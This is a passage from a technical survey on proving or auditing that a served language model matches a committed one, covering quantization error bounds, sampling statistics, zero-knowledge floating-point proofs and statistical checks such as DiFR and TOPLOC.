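The size of the region matters just as much. For a network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, symbolic tracking at 8 bits proved 24 of 25 tasks when inputs could vary by 3 steps out of 255. It proved 8 at 13 steps and 5 at 26 steps, about a tenth of the input range. The average width of the bounds rose from 0.01 to 209.6. At 4 bits, the symbolic expressions accumulated the large rounding errors, so symbolic tracking proved none of the 25 tasks with the smallest region, while plain intervals proved 15.

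Symbolic tracking alone proved 60.19% of 2,700 tasks at 4 to 10 bits. Adding the solver raised the share to 85.67%, and giving it the difference intervals for hidden neurons raised the share to 88.59%. The other tasks reached the one-hour limit. Zhang and colleagues left the largest digit classifier out of this test to save time and computing resources.

QEBVerif therefore gives useful region bounds for small networks, but language models are much larger and have a different architecture. The feed-forward layers of Qwen3-32B produce about 1.6 million hidden values for every token, over 300 times the number of neurons in the largest network tested. QEBVerif supports only feed-forward networks with ReLU, and Zhang and colleagues leave other architectures to future work. A version for transformers would need rules for products of two activations, softmax and normalization. It would also need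 a sensible input region, because changing a prompt means replacing whole tokens, and there is no obvious equivalent of changing a pixel by a few grey levels.

Better mathematical methods can tighten the bounds. An earlier method by Li and colleagues bounded quantization error with semidefinite programming, which optimizes over matrices, but according to Zhang and colleagues it worked only on networks with 10 neurons per hidden layer. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) reports that standard linear and semidefinite methods for checking a single ReLU network still give overly conservative results. Rosen adds constraints that prevent certain quantities from being negative, which made the bounds consistently tighter than the standard semidefinite method's and often exact. This method applies to one network at a time, so it would have to be adapted to bound the difference between two.

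### Interval analysis inside a proof

The divergence also affects the calculation of the bound in robustness proofs. Zhong and colleagues measured this drift in PANDA but did not prove a limit on it. In networks with tanh activations and layers of 1,024 neurons, the average drift rose from 0.39% with two layers to 6.33% with four.

Zhong and colleagues name Azkaban, another 2026 system, as a possible way to prove a limit on the divergence. Azkaban, by Das, Ng and colleagues, produces zero-knowledge proofs about DeepZono, a robustness analysis that encloses all the values each neuron can take. Zhong and colleagues say Azkaban uses interval analysis in fixed-point arithmetic to keep the conclusion sound after quantization. They report that PANDA has faster and much smaller proofs than Azkaban.

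The usual way to make such a calculation sound is to round outward. Multiplying 0.313 by 0.627 gives 0.196251, or 50.24 in units of 1/256. The program stores 50 as a lower end and 51 as an upper end, rather than only the nearest integer, 50. Later steps round lower ends down and upper ends up, so the exact result always stays between them. In PANDA's setting, the prover would then show that the upper end of the bound is zero or negative. The program has to store about twice as many numbers. The intervals also widen with every step, so it would fail to prove some true claims.

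Outward rounding accounts for rounding in the arithmetic but not in the original weights, so each weight needs an interval too. An unclipped weight with scale s lies within s/2 of its rounded value w̃, so the analysis can use the interval from w̃ − s/2 to w̃ + s/2. A robustness proof over these intervals holds for every real-valued network that rounds to the committed integers, including the original. It would therefore also rule out the trick from the previous section, in which a developer searches those networks for one that passes the tests. However, wider intervals make the claim harder to prove.

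Zhong and colleagues call a provable limit on the drift inherently difficult, partly because floating-point computation has errors of its own. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, describes the same problem for certification in general: nearly all methods have soundness proofs for exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network runs in floating point. QEBVerif also compares the integer model with a real-valued network. To reach the deployed model, one has to add a second distance:

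|integer − floating-point| ≤ |integer − real| + |real − floating-point|.

The second distance is not negligible, because rounding a number to BF16 can change it by up to about 0.4%, and every layer rounds at many points.

### When the top answer cannot change

A bound on the difference between the two models' scores guarantees that they give the same top answer if that answer's lead is large enough. Suppose every output score differs by at most E between the models, and one model's top answer leads every other answer by more than 2E. Then that answer is also the other model's top answer.

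To prove this, write z for the first model's scores and z′ for the second's. For any other answer j,

z′_a − z′_j ≥ (z_a − E) − (z_j + E) = (z_a − z_j) − 2E > 0.

The factor of 2 is necessary because the top score can fall by E while another score rises by E. If the margin is exactly 2E, the two scores could tie.

The argument works in both directions, so a customer can apply it to the integer model's scores, which the proof covers. A proof that the integer model chose its top token already has to show that no other token scored higher. Proving a lead of more than 2E uses the same comparisons with a different constant.

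Bounding the error in the differences between scores is better than bounding the error in each score. If all scores rise by 10, then E, the largest error in any score, is 10, and the condition requires a margin above 20, although no difference has changed. If D is the largest error in the top answer's lead over any other answer, a margin above D is enough, and D is never more than 2E. In its classification tasks, QEBVerif bounds only the error in the predicted class's score, which does not ensure that the class stays on top, since another class's score could rise.

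If a language model always chooses its top token and the condition holds at every position, the quantized version's whole reply is certain to be identical to the floating-point version's.

### A certificate for one prompt

The simplest way to check one prompt is to run the floating-point model and compare the replies. The checker needs the original weights for this, and the comparison covers only one run on one machine. A certificate could do more. It would allow someone with only the integer model's proof to conclude that the floating-point model gives the same reply in any batch. Such a certificate would need:

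- a limit on how far any permitted floating-point run can depart from the ideal network on this prompt
- a limit on how far the integer model departs from the ideal network on this prompt
- a proof that the prover calculated both limits correctly and rounded them up
- a margin in the integer model that exceeds the combined limit.

The error from adding numbers in different orders can be bounded. If each addition has a relative rounding error of at most u, the total error from adding n numbers in any order is at most about (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values. For 5,120 products added in FP32, that is about 0.03% of the sum of absolute values. One limit can therefore cover every batch size and every way of splitting the sum, provided the provider states which formats the hardware uses.

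The second limit is easier to calculate for one prompt than for a region, because the prover knows the actual activations. It can use the attention weights and the size of each vector before normalization, and it can check that the chosen experts' scores exceed the others' by a safe margin. The calculation would take roughly one extra matrix product for each existing one, with the weights replaced by their absolute values.

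A limit computed from absolute values discards the signs, so it grows by the full gain at every layer and would soon exceed any margin. A useful certificate for a deep model would have to account for cancellation across many layers, as symbolic analysis does, and still be provable with a practical amount of computation. Some systems avoid the problem by building an error threshold into the statement they prove.

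Even a perfect analysis could not certify every prompt. When two tokens tie for first place in the floating-point model, the margin is zero, so no error limit above zero can guarantee that the quantized model picks the same token. Felicio's median rate for such ties in BF16 is 1.16% of steps. If ties occurred independently at that rate, only about 31% of 100-token replies would have none.

### Estimating the disagreement rate

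Sampling needs no knowledge of how the networks work inside. A tester draws n inputs independently from the distribution of interest, runs both models on each, and records the share on which they disagree. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far this observed share p̂ can be from the true rate p:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 inputs, t is about 0.014, so the true rate is within 1.4 percentage points of the observed one with at least 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible inputs. Halving t takes four times as many inputs.

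The inequality also applies to the average of any measure between 0 and 1, such as total variation. It doesn't apply to KL divergence, which has no upper limit. If the integer model gives almost no probability to a likely token on one input, that input could dominate the average, and a sample could easily miss it.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when disagreements are rare, because it allows for the most variable case, a disagreement rate of 50%. If the models disagree on 100 of 10,000 inputs, the usual normal approximation puts the true rate within about 0.2 points of 1%.

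If the two models disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreements in n inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3. A tester who sees no disagreements can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 inputs without a disagreement, the limit is 0.03%. At that rate, a service that answers a million prompts a day could still give about 300 replies a day that differ from the original model's. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes 3 million inputs without a disagreement.

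No feasible sample of images can establish a bound over a whole region. A digit image has 784 pixels. If each pixel may change by up to 3 grey levels, it can take at least four values, so the region contains more than 10^470 images.

Sampling can, however, provide a substitute for the missing error limit in the margin condition. A tester measures D, the largest error in the top answer's lead, on 999 random prompts and records the highest value. A new prompt from the same distribution has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding that value, because each of the 1,000 prompts, including the new one, is equally likely to have the largest error. If the customer trusts only answers with an integer margin above the recorded value, at most 0.1% of all prompts will have a trusted answer that differs from the original model's. If only half the prompts have a margin that large, up to 0.2% of the trusted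 answers will differ.

The threshold could be high. If Sable's margin errors on MMLU followed a normal distribution with a typical size of 2 nats, the largest of 999 errors would usually be nearly 7 nats. The median margin was 8.3 nats for Qwen2.5-32B and below 6 for both Qwen3 models, so this method would cover most questions for Qwen2.5-32B and fewer than half for each Qwen3 model.

### When the sampling bounds fail

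All of these calculations assume independent inputs, but language-model tests usually count token positions in running text, where neighbouring positions share a topic, a style and nearly all of their preceding text. Solberg compared top tokens at 296,815 positions in 145 windows of Wikipedia text. If the positions were independent, Hoeffding's inequality would put the true disagreement rate within 0.25 percentage points of the measured rate. If only the windows are independent, the inequality applies to the 145 window averages, and the margin is 11 points.

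The real uncertainty is probably between these extremes. For m positions per window with an average correlation of ρ, the sample is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent positions. A correlation of just 0.01 would reduce Solberg's 296,815 positions to about 13,800. A tester can avoid the problem by taking one random position from each of many unrelated texts, or by calculating the uncertainty from the variation between texts. For whole replies, each prompt should count once.

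A rate bound also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. If customers' prompts are distributed differently, the disagreement rate can change by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. For example, if 10% of customers' prompts are legal contracts and the test contained none, the true rate could be nearly 10 percentage points higher than the measured one. If the test distribution contains every kind of prompt but some are up to k times as common in practice, the rate can be up to k times as high, so a limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3% for k = 10. FlashProve's two figures, 6.8% and 9.4%, come from different texts in the same Wikipedia collection, so the rate can differ substantially even between similar sources.

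Choosing a model after seeing the results weakens the bound. If a developer tries 100 calibrations on the same 10,000 inputs and keeps the one with the lowest disagreement, that low disagreement may be partly luck. The tester can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk among the 100 candidates, which widens Hoeffding's margin from 1.4 to 2.0 points and raises the limit after zero disagreements from 0.03% to 0.076%. Testing the chosen version on new inputs makes this correction unnecessary.

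An adversary who chooses the inputs can search for a disagreement, as in the earlier example of the reworded loan application. Even at a rate of 0.03%, random search finds one after about 3,300 attempts on average. A bound on the rate can therefore help estimate how often ordinary customers are affected, but it cannot rule out that someone could produce a disagreement on purpose.

The developer may also be the adversary, since a developer can build a model that behaves differently once quantized. If the developer knows the test inputs in advance, agreement on them is no evidence that the models agree elsewhere. The tester should therefore draw the inputs only after the developer has committed to both models. The rate bound then holds even for a malicious developer, but it still allows rare failures. If the models differ on one prompt in a million, a random sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance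 of including such a prompt.

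## Proofs about the floating-point or real-valued result itself

A provider can remove the gap between the proved model and the deployed one by serving the integer model. It can also keep serving the floating-point model and change the statement that the customer checks. It can then prove either that the floating-point operations were carried out correctly or that the output is close to what the network would give with unlimited precision. If neither proof is practical, an auditor can check the run statistically.

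### The steps of one floating-point addition

A small format with 4 significant bits, half as many as BF16, shows why floating-point arithmetic takes so much work to prove. It writes every number as an integer from 8 to 15 times a power of two, so 15 is 15 × 2^0 and 2.75 is 11 × 2^−2. Adding the two takes four steps:

1. Align the exponents. They differ by 2, so 15 becomes 60 × 2^−2.
2. Add the integers. The sum is 71 × 2^−2, or 17.75.
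3. Normalize. In binary, 71 has seven digits, three more than the format can hold, so the exponent rises by 3 and the integer shrinks by a factor of 8.
4. Round. 71/8 is 8.875, which rounds to 9, and the result is 9 × 2^1 = 18.

Only the second step is a single equation in a proof. To align the exponents, the prover has to show which is larger and look up the power of two for their difference. To normalize, it has to show that 71 lies between 64 and 127, because a different number of surplus digits would change the result. Rounding needs a quotient, a remainder and range checks, as rescaling does, plus a rule for ties. If the quotient rounds up to 16, the prover has to normalize again. Negative numbers add cases, because subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves too few digits instead of too many.

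An integer model can add up 5,120 products with plain additions and rescale once at the end, whereas a floating-point sum repeats all four steps for every term. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites circuits that use 2,456 Boolean gates (operations on single bits) for an addition in 32-bit single precision and 8,854 for a multiplication. In 64-bit double precision, an addition uses 15,637 gates and a multiplication 44,899.

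Rounding also rules out an algebraic shortcut for checking matrix products. Over a field, a verifier can check that AB = C by picking a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For n × n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³. If a processor has rounded the entries of C, A(Br) and Cr no longer match, so a proof of the rounded result has to check each multiplication individually.

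### From exact rounding to a permitted error

Early systems included ways to avoid this work. A conversion like the one in *Mystique* (2021) lets a prover compute matrix products in integers and use floating point only for functions that need its range. The integer parts of the proved function still round differently from a floating-point server.

Garg and colleagues (2022) relaxed the statement being proved, so that a result counts as correct if its relative error is at most some δ. In the addition above, exact rounding allows only 18, while δ = 1/8 allows anything between about 15.5 and 20, which in this format means 16 or 18. The prover no longer has to show how it rounded, but a dishonest prover can choose either value.

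ZIP, the system that Riasi and colleagues built, applies this idea to nonlinear functions in double precision. The server computes a function such as GELU in ordinary floating point and passes the result y to the next layer. For the proof, ZIP also has a public table of polynomials that approximate the function, eight of them for GELU on inputs from −5 to 5. The prover then shows that:

- the coefficients it used form one complete row of the table, in order
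- the input u lies in the interval that belongs to this row
- the polynomial's value f(u) satisfies |y − f(u)| ≤ δ|f(u)|.

If the prover did not have to use a complete row, it could cheat by mixing coefficients from several polynomials. To avoid absolute values, the prover sets a = y − f(u) and b = δ·f(u) and shows that (a + b)(b − a) is not negative. One GELU takes 5,830 equations this way, compared with an estimated 6.8 million for evaluating the function directly in double precision.

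An honest server loses no accuracy, because later layers receive y rather than its polynomial approximation. If the server is dishonest, the proof guarantees only that each nonlinear output lies within δ of that approximation. The tolerance δ is 0.09% for the activation functions ELU and SELU, 0.9% for the exponential and the inverse square root, and 9% for GELU. GELU probably needs a larger tolerance because its output is close to zero for negative inputs, where a small absolute error is a large relative one.

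A tolerance of 9% can change an answer. Suppose the gap between two class scores consists of GELU outputs that contribute +10 in total and others that contribute −9, so the first class leads by 1. A cheating provider can lower the first group by 9% and raise the second by 9%. The gap becomes 9.10 − 9.81 = −0.71, and the other class wins. With a tolerance of 0.09%, the gap would stay above 0.98. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious prover can choose another value within the permitted error, but their formal definition of soundness requires the model's exact output, which these checks do not enforce.

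ZIP's proofs are slow even for small networks.

| Network | Parameters | Task | Proving time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | Recognizing handwritten digits | 14 to 21 minutes | 6 minutes |
| mini-BERT | 11 million | Judging whether a film review is positive | 37 hours | 51 minutes |

The LeNet-5 times depend on the activation function and were measured with a shortcut that checks random combinations of the linear equations, with a small tolerance for rounding. Without the shortcut, proving takes 40 to 47 minutes. For mini-BERT, matrix products and other linear steps take 34.5 of the 37 hours, so a better method for nonlinear functions would save little time. Riasi and colleagues describe ZIP as an unoptimized proof of concept and expect parallel provers and special hardware to make it much faster.

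Riasi and colleagues justify the extra work by the accuracy it preserves. Their mini-BERT classified 85.65% of reviews correctly in double precision and 77.14% in fixed point (integers with a fixed scale). That loss of 8.5 points is about eleven times ZKTorch's loss on BERT, though on a different task. They don't report how many bits the fixed-point version used. For another network, which estimates people's ages from photographs, they list the fixed-point result as "no convergence". Convergence is a property of training, so they may have trained that version in fixed point instead of converting a finished network. The comparison shows that a poor conversion can ruin a model, but it doesn't show that 64-bit arithmetic is needed to avoid this when the conversion is done carefully.

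Providers also don't serve language models in double precision. A ZIP proof would therefore be about a more precise function than the BF16 model customers use, and the two would still differ by BF16's rounding errors.

### Floating-point proofs for a language model

Yoon and colleagues estimated how long such a proof would take for Qwen2.5-14B with the floating-point method that ZIP uses for linear layers. The estimate covers one input token and the seven weight matrices in one of the model's 48 blocks. For each matrix, they proved only eight columns of the output and scaled the time to the full width, which is at most 13,824 columns.

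| | Floating point (estimated) | 16-bit integers (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven matrix products in one block | 33.9 hours | 95.5 seconds |

The ratio is about 1,280, hence their figure of more than 1,200. Proving all 48 blocks for a single token would take about 67 days, and the floating-point prover needs 73 to 139 times as much memory. Nonlinear functions would add to this.

The ratio reflects differences between the proof systems as well as the arithmetic, because the integer proofs ran in DeepProve and the floating-point proofs ran in a different system. The ratio could also be larger for a longer prompt. The shortcut using a random vector saves no work with one token, but with thousands of tokens it would greatly reduce the work for integers and not for floating point.

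### Whether the proof would match a GPU run

Even if a provider could prove every operation, the proof would have to fix an order of additions, which the model does not specify. A server that added in a different order could give a different reply.

GPUs also don't follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, for every addition. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, the matrix unit of Nvidia's A100 adds eight products to a running total in a single step. It aligns all nine numbers with the largest, cuts off bits outside a 26-bit window, adds the rest as integers and truncates the result. Separate units approximate exponentials and square roots, and the last digits of their results can differ from the correctly rounded values. A proof that assumes every addition follows IEEE 754 would therefore describe a different computation, even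 if it had the order of the additions right.

The emulator in that work models all these decisions in software and runs on an ordinary CPU. For Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every intermediate value of a feed-forward block on four types of GPU. For an attention block with 4,000 tokens, it matched all 71 million values that the test recorded. It also reproduced a full pass through the model on an A100. To repeat a run in this way, an inspector needs a record of:

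- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format the server used
- how the server divided the model among GPUs, both for reading the prompt and for generating the reply
- the software versions and any custom GPU programs
- the batch size at each pass through the model.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per pass. If the server reads some prompts while generating other replies in the same pass, the record must also include each request's stage and length. Random word choice also requires recording the seed and sampling settings.

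The method fails when parallel threads add to the same memory cell in whatever order they arrive. Among the tested models, this happened only with certain programs for unpacking integer weights, and it made repeated runs of Kimi-K2-Thinking differ. On an H100 with 100-token prompts, 37.9% of the values that a proprietary Nvidia program computed for one matrix product differed from the emulation, but none differed with 250-token prompts. The emulator does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, although Qwen3's code suggests that they need no new kinds of operation.

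Emulation is slow, but an inspector needs to repeat only a random sample of sequences. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, checking 3,200 sequences a day would take the raw computing power of about three server CPUs, and at least ten times that with emulation. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, a sample of this size would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

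A cryptographic proof about a floating-point run could extend Solberg's statement y = F(W, x, r) to y = F(W, x, r, c), where c is the recorded configuration. Emulation alone is not such a proof, but the emulator computes this function with integer operations and tables, so a proof system could in principle prove the computation. Some of the tables would be very large, since a full table for a function of a 32-bit number has 4.3 billion entries, 64 times as many as Sable's shared table.

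Because the batch size alone can change a reply, a cheating provider that can declare any batch size could also try several, keep the reply it likes best, and generate a valid proof for it. The customer would need some evidence that the provider fixed the configuration c before it saw the replies.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes proving BF16 and FP32 operations directly for training runs, where the arithmetic is the same. The circuit would take about 90 equations for each multiplication and addition. For functions such as GELU, a table can list all 65,536 BF16 inputs, so it would avoid the range and spacing problems of the tables in integer models.

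Even at 90 equations, one token through a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 2.9 trillion equations. The auditor would therefore choose 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, and the trainer would prove only those. If at least 1% of the entries were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 10^−20. But this would show only that fewer than 1% of the entries are wrong, which is weak protection for a single reply. About 1,500 of 152,000 token scores could still be wrong, and a single wrong score can change the next word.

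Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose making the GPUs add in a fixed order, which they estimate would slow training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Their circuit rounds to the nearest number after every addition, but an A100 truncates after adding groups of eight products. The circuit would have to follow the GPU's rule to prove what the GPU computed. The researchers have not built the system. They list 13 open problems and expect a deployable prototype to take about three years.

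### Closeness to the exact result

A proof does not have to reproduce anyone's rounding if it is about the ideal real-valued network. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, give a protocol for such statements. Let C(x) be the exact output of a calculation on input x, and y the output that the prover claims. The protocol has two thresholds, with Δ₀ smaller than Δ:

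- If |y − C(x)| ≤ Δ₀, the verifier always accepts an honest prover.
- If |y − C(x)| > Δ, the verifier rejects any prover, except with a small probability ε.

The protocol guarantees nothing for errors between the two thresholds. Some gap is unavoidable because the prover and the verifier both round their own calculations and cannot tell an error just below a limit from one just above it.

The protocol is based on sum-check, a standard method for verifying the sum of a huge number of values of one polynomial in many variables. In each round, the prover sends a polynomial in a single variable, and the verifier replaces that variable with a random number. After the last round, the verifier has only one value of the original polynomial left to check.

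In a finite field, a false claim stays false after a round unless the random number is a root of the difference between the prover's polynomial and the correct one, which is very unlikely in a large field. With approximate numbers, the difference can become tiny without being zero, so a cheating prover could shrink its error a little in every round until a verifier that tolerates rounding errors overlooks it.

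Bitan and colleagues (2026) solved this problem for a single sum by bounding how often a polynomial can be small. In the version that Das and colleagues use, the verifier draws r from N evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane. If f is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most D and M is its largest absolute value on the circle, then

P( |f(r)| ≤ αM ) ≤ D · (α^(1/D) + 1/N).

For D = 2, α = 10^−6 and a large N, the right-hand side is about 0.2%. The difference at the random point is therefore more than a millionth of its largest value with probability at least about 99.8%.

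Bitan and colleagues left open how to verify a whole circuit, in which the results of one layer feed into the next. Das and colleagues combine their method with GKR, a 2008 protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. GKR turns a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer before it, until only a claim about the input is left, which the verifier checks itself. Each step produces two claims, which GKR normally merges into one claim at a random point on the line between their two points. That point usually lies off the unit circle, where the bound above doesn't apply. Das and colleagues instead multiply one claim by a random number from the circle and add it to the other, which leaves the points unchanged.

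### Why depth takes precision

An error that can shrink by a factor of 1,000 in each round may be 10^60 times smaller after 20 rounds, and the verifier needs about 200 bits to distinguish an error that small from zero. Das and colleagues therefore work backward from the final check, calculating how large an error must be at each earlier step for the final check to detect it. The number of bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, and so to the depth of the circuit. It grows slightly faster because a deeper circuit gives a cheating prover more chances, so each round has to be more reliable to keep the total risk below ε.

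The constant of proportionality is large. For a circuit with 10 layers of about a million operations each and an ε of 1%, the simplest version of the protocol has a D of 2 and takes 60 rounds per layer. The sufficient condition that Das and colleagues derive then comes to about 40 bits per round, or 24,000 bits in total. A neural network would need many more layers because each operation in these circuits has only two inputs, so adding up 5,120 products alone takes 13 layers. A tighter analysis might lower these numbers considerably.

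No ordinary server computes to 24,000 bits, so its output would miss Δ₀ by a wide margin, and the protocol would not guarantee that the verifier accepts it. The provider could instead compute a second output y′ at high precision and prove that y′ is within Δ of C(x). The customer can compare this with the served output y directly, because

|y − C(x)| ≤ |y − y′| + Δ.

If the top token in the server's floating-point output leads by more than twice this amount, the ideal network would choose the same token. The customer would know this without anyone having modelled the GPU.

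Neither method has yet produced a proof about a neural network. The protocol of Bitan and colleagues covers only single sums, and the work of Das and colleagues is theoretical and has not been implemented. Their circuits contain only additions and multiplications, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial replacements, and C(x) would be the exact output of the modified network. A zero-knowledge version exists for calculations with private inputs, which could include a model's weights.

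### Statistical checks with a shared seed

An auditor who has the weights can rerun the model and check whether any differences from the provider's results look like rounding. Like the looser token tests discussed earlier, this can let a dishonest provider choose among many replies. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces this freedom by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed.

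Many servers choose a token by multiplying a random number by the temperature setting, adding the result to each token's score, and taking the token with the highest total. A separate random number is drawn for each token, and an auditor with the same seed gets the same numbers. The auditor runs the model once over the whole reply and records, at each position, how far the reported token's total falls below the highest total. Suppose the highest total is 5.30 and another token has a total of 5.25. If the provider reports the second token, the gap is 0.05, which rounding could explain. If it reports a token with a total of 2.0, the gap is 3.3, even if that token would have been plausible with other random numbers.

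Karvonen and colleagues tested a method called Token-DiFR on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on several types of hardware. Honest providers reported the same token as the auditor at more than 98% of positions. Karvonen and colleagues also tested Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed copy of some of the model's internal values with its reply.

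| Deviation from the agreed BF16 model | Method | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in 4 bits | Token-DiFR | about 300 |
| Stored keys and values in 8 bits | Token-DiFR | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Weights in 4 bits | Activation-DiFR | 2 to 4 |
| Stored keys and values in 8 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B | Activation-DiFR | 16 to 20 |

When the researchers lowered the 4-bit model's temperature to 0.89, its tokens became as probable on average as the original model's. A simpler test that only measures how probable the reported tokens are then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit weights.

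Detection gets harder when honest runs vary more. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR's average gap could reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the agreed 1.0 when the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider, but not when the comparison included several types of GPU.

TOPLOC (2025), an earlier method by Ong and colleagues, also relies on internal values. The provider sends the positions and sizes of the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, packed into a polynomial to save space. According to Karvonen and colleagues, TOPLOC's single threshold for all models is too coarse to detect quantization. With thresholds fitted to each model, TOPLOC also detected 4-bit weights within a few tokens. Activation-DiFR matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data. In the hardest test, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, compared with 32 for TOPLOC.

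Internal values show that the right model processed a text, but not that it wrote the text. A provider could use a small model to write the reply, then run the large model over it once to produce the values. This costs less than generating the reply with the large model, because a GPU can process a finished text 3 to 5 times as fast as it can generate one. Token-DiFR, by contrast, tests the choice of words.

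All these guarantees are weaker than a proof's soundness, which covers every feasible cheating strategy. DiFR's thresholds come from experiments with particular deviations, at a setting where 1% of honest batches fail. A new kind of attack might be harder to detect. The auditor also needs the weights, so customers of a closed model would have to rely on someone else's audit.

A single altered word is particularly hard to detect. The auditor caps each gap so that rare outliers don't dominate the average. For detecting quantization, Karvonen and colleagues recommend a cap that only one honest token in 1,000 exceeds. About 26% of honest 300-token replies contain such a token, and after capping, one replaced word can't add more to the average than that token does. With a cap that only one honest token in 100,000 exceeds, the share would fall to 0.3%. The researchers found that this higher cap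 works better for rare errors.

### Opening parts of a committed run

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to its execution trace, which is all the intermediate values of a run. It then reveals a few of these values along random paths from the output back to the input, and the verifier checks that they are consistent with each other. Producing this evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof.

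The method relies on the statistical assumption that neural networks which behave differently also have clearly different traces. Experiments on the image classifier ResNet-18 and on Llama-2-7B supported this assumption. The method also detected several attempts to construct a false trace, for example by adjusting values step by step until they fit. Better attacks might still succeed, however, and the assumption may be weakest for two versions of the same model that differ only in precision.

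Anchuri and colleagues accept a lower chance of catching any one false reply and rely on repeated checks or penalties. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a cheating provider, 100 independent checks have a 99.4% chance of catching it at least once. That can deter a provider that wants to save money on every request, but it gives little assurance to a customer who cares about one particular reply.

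They also describe a protocol for two competing servers, which identifies the correct output if at least one server is honest. In such protocols, the servers usually halve the part of the computation on which they disagree, over and over, until a single step remains, and the verifier checks that step. For a trillion steps, this takes about 40 rounds. Two honest servers that round differently would also disagree, so they would have to add in the same order or agree on a tolerance first.
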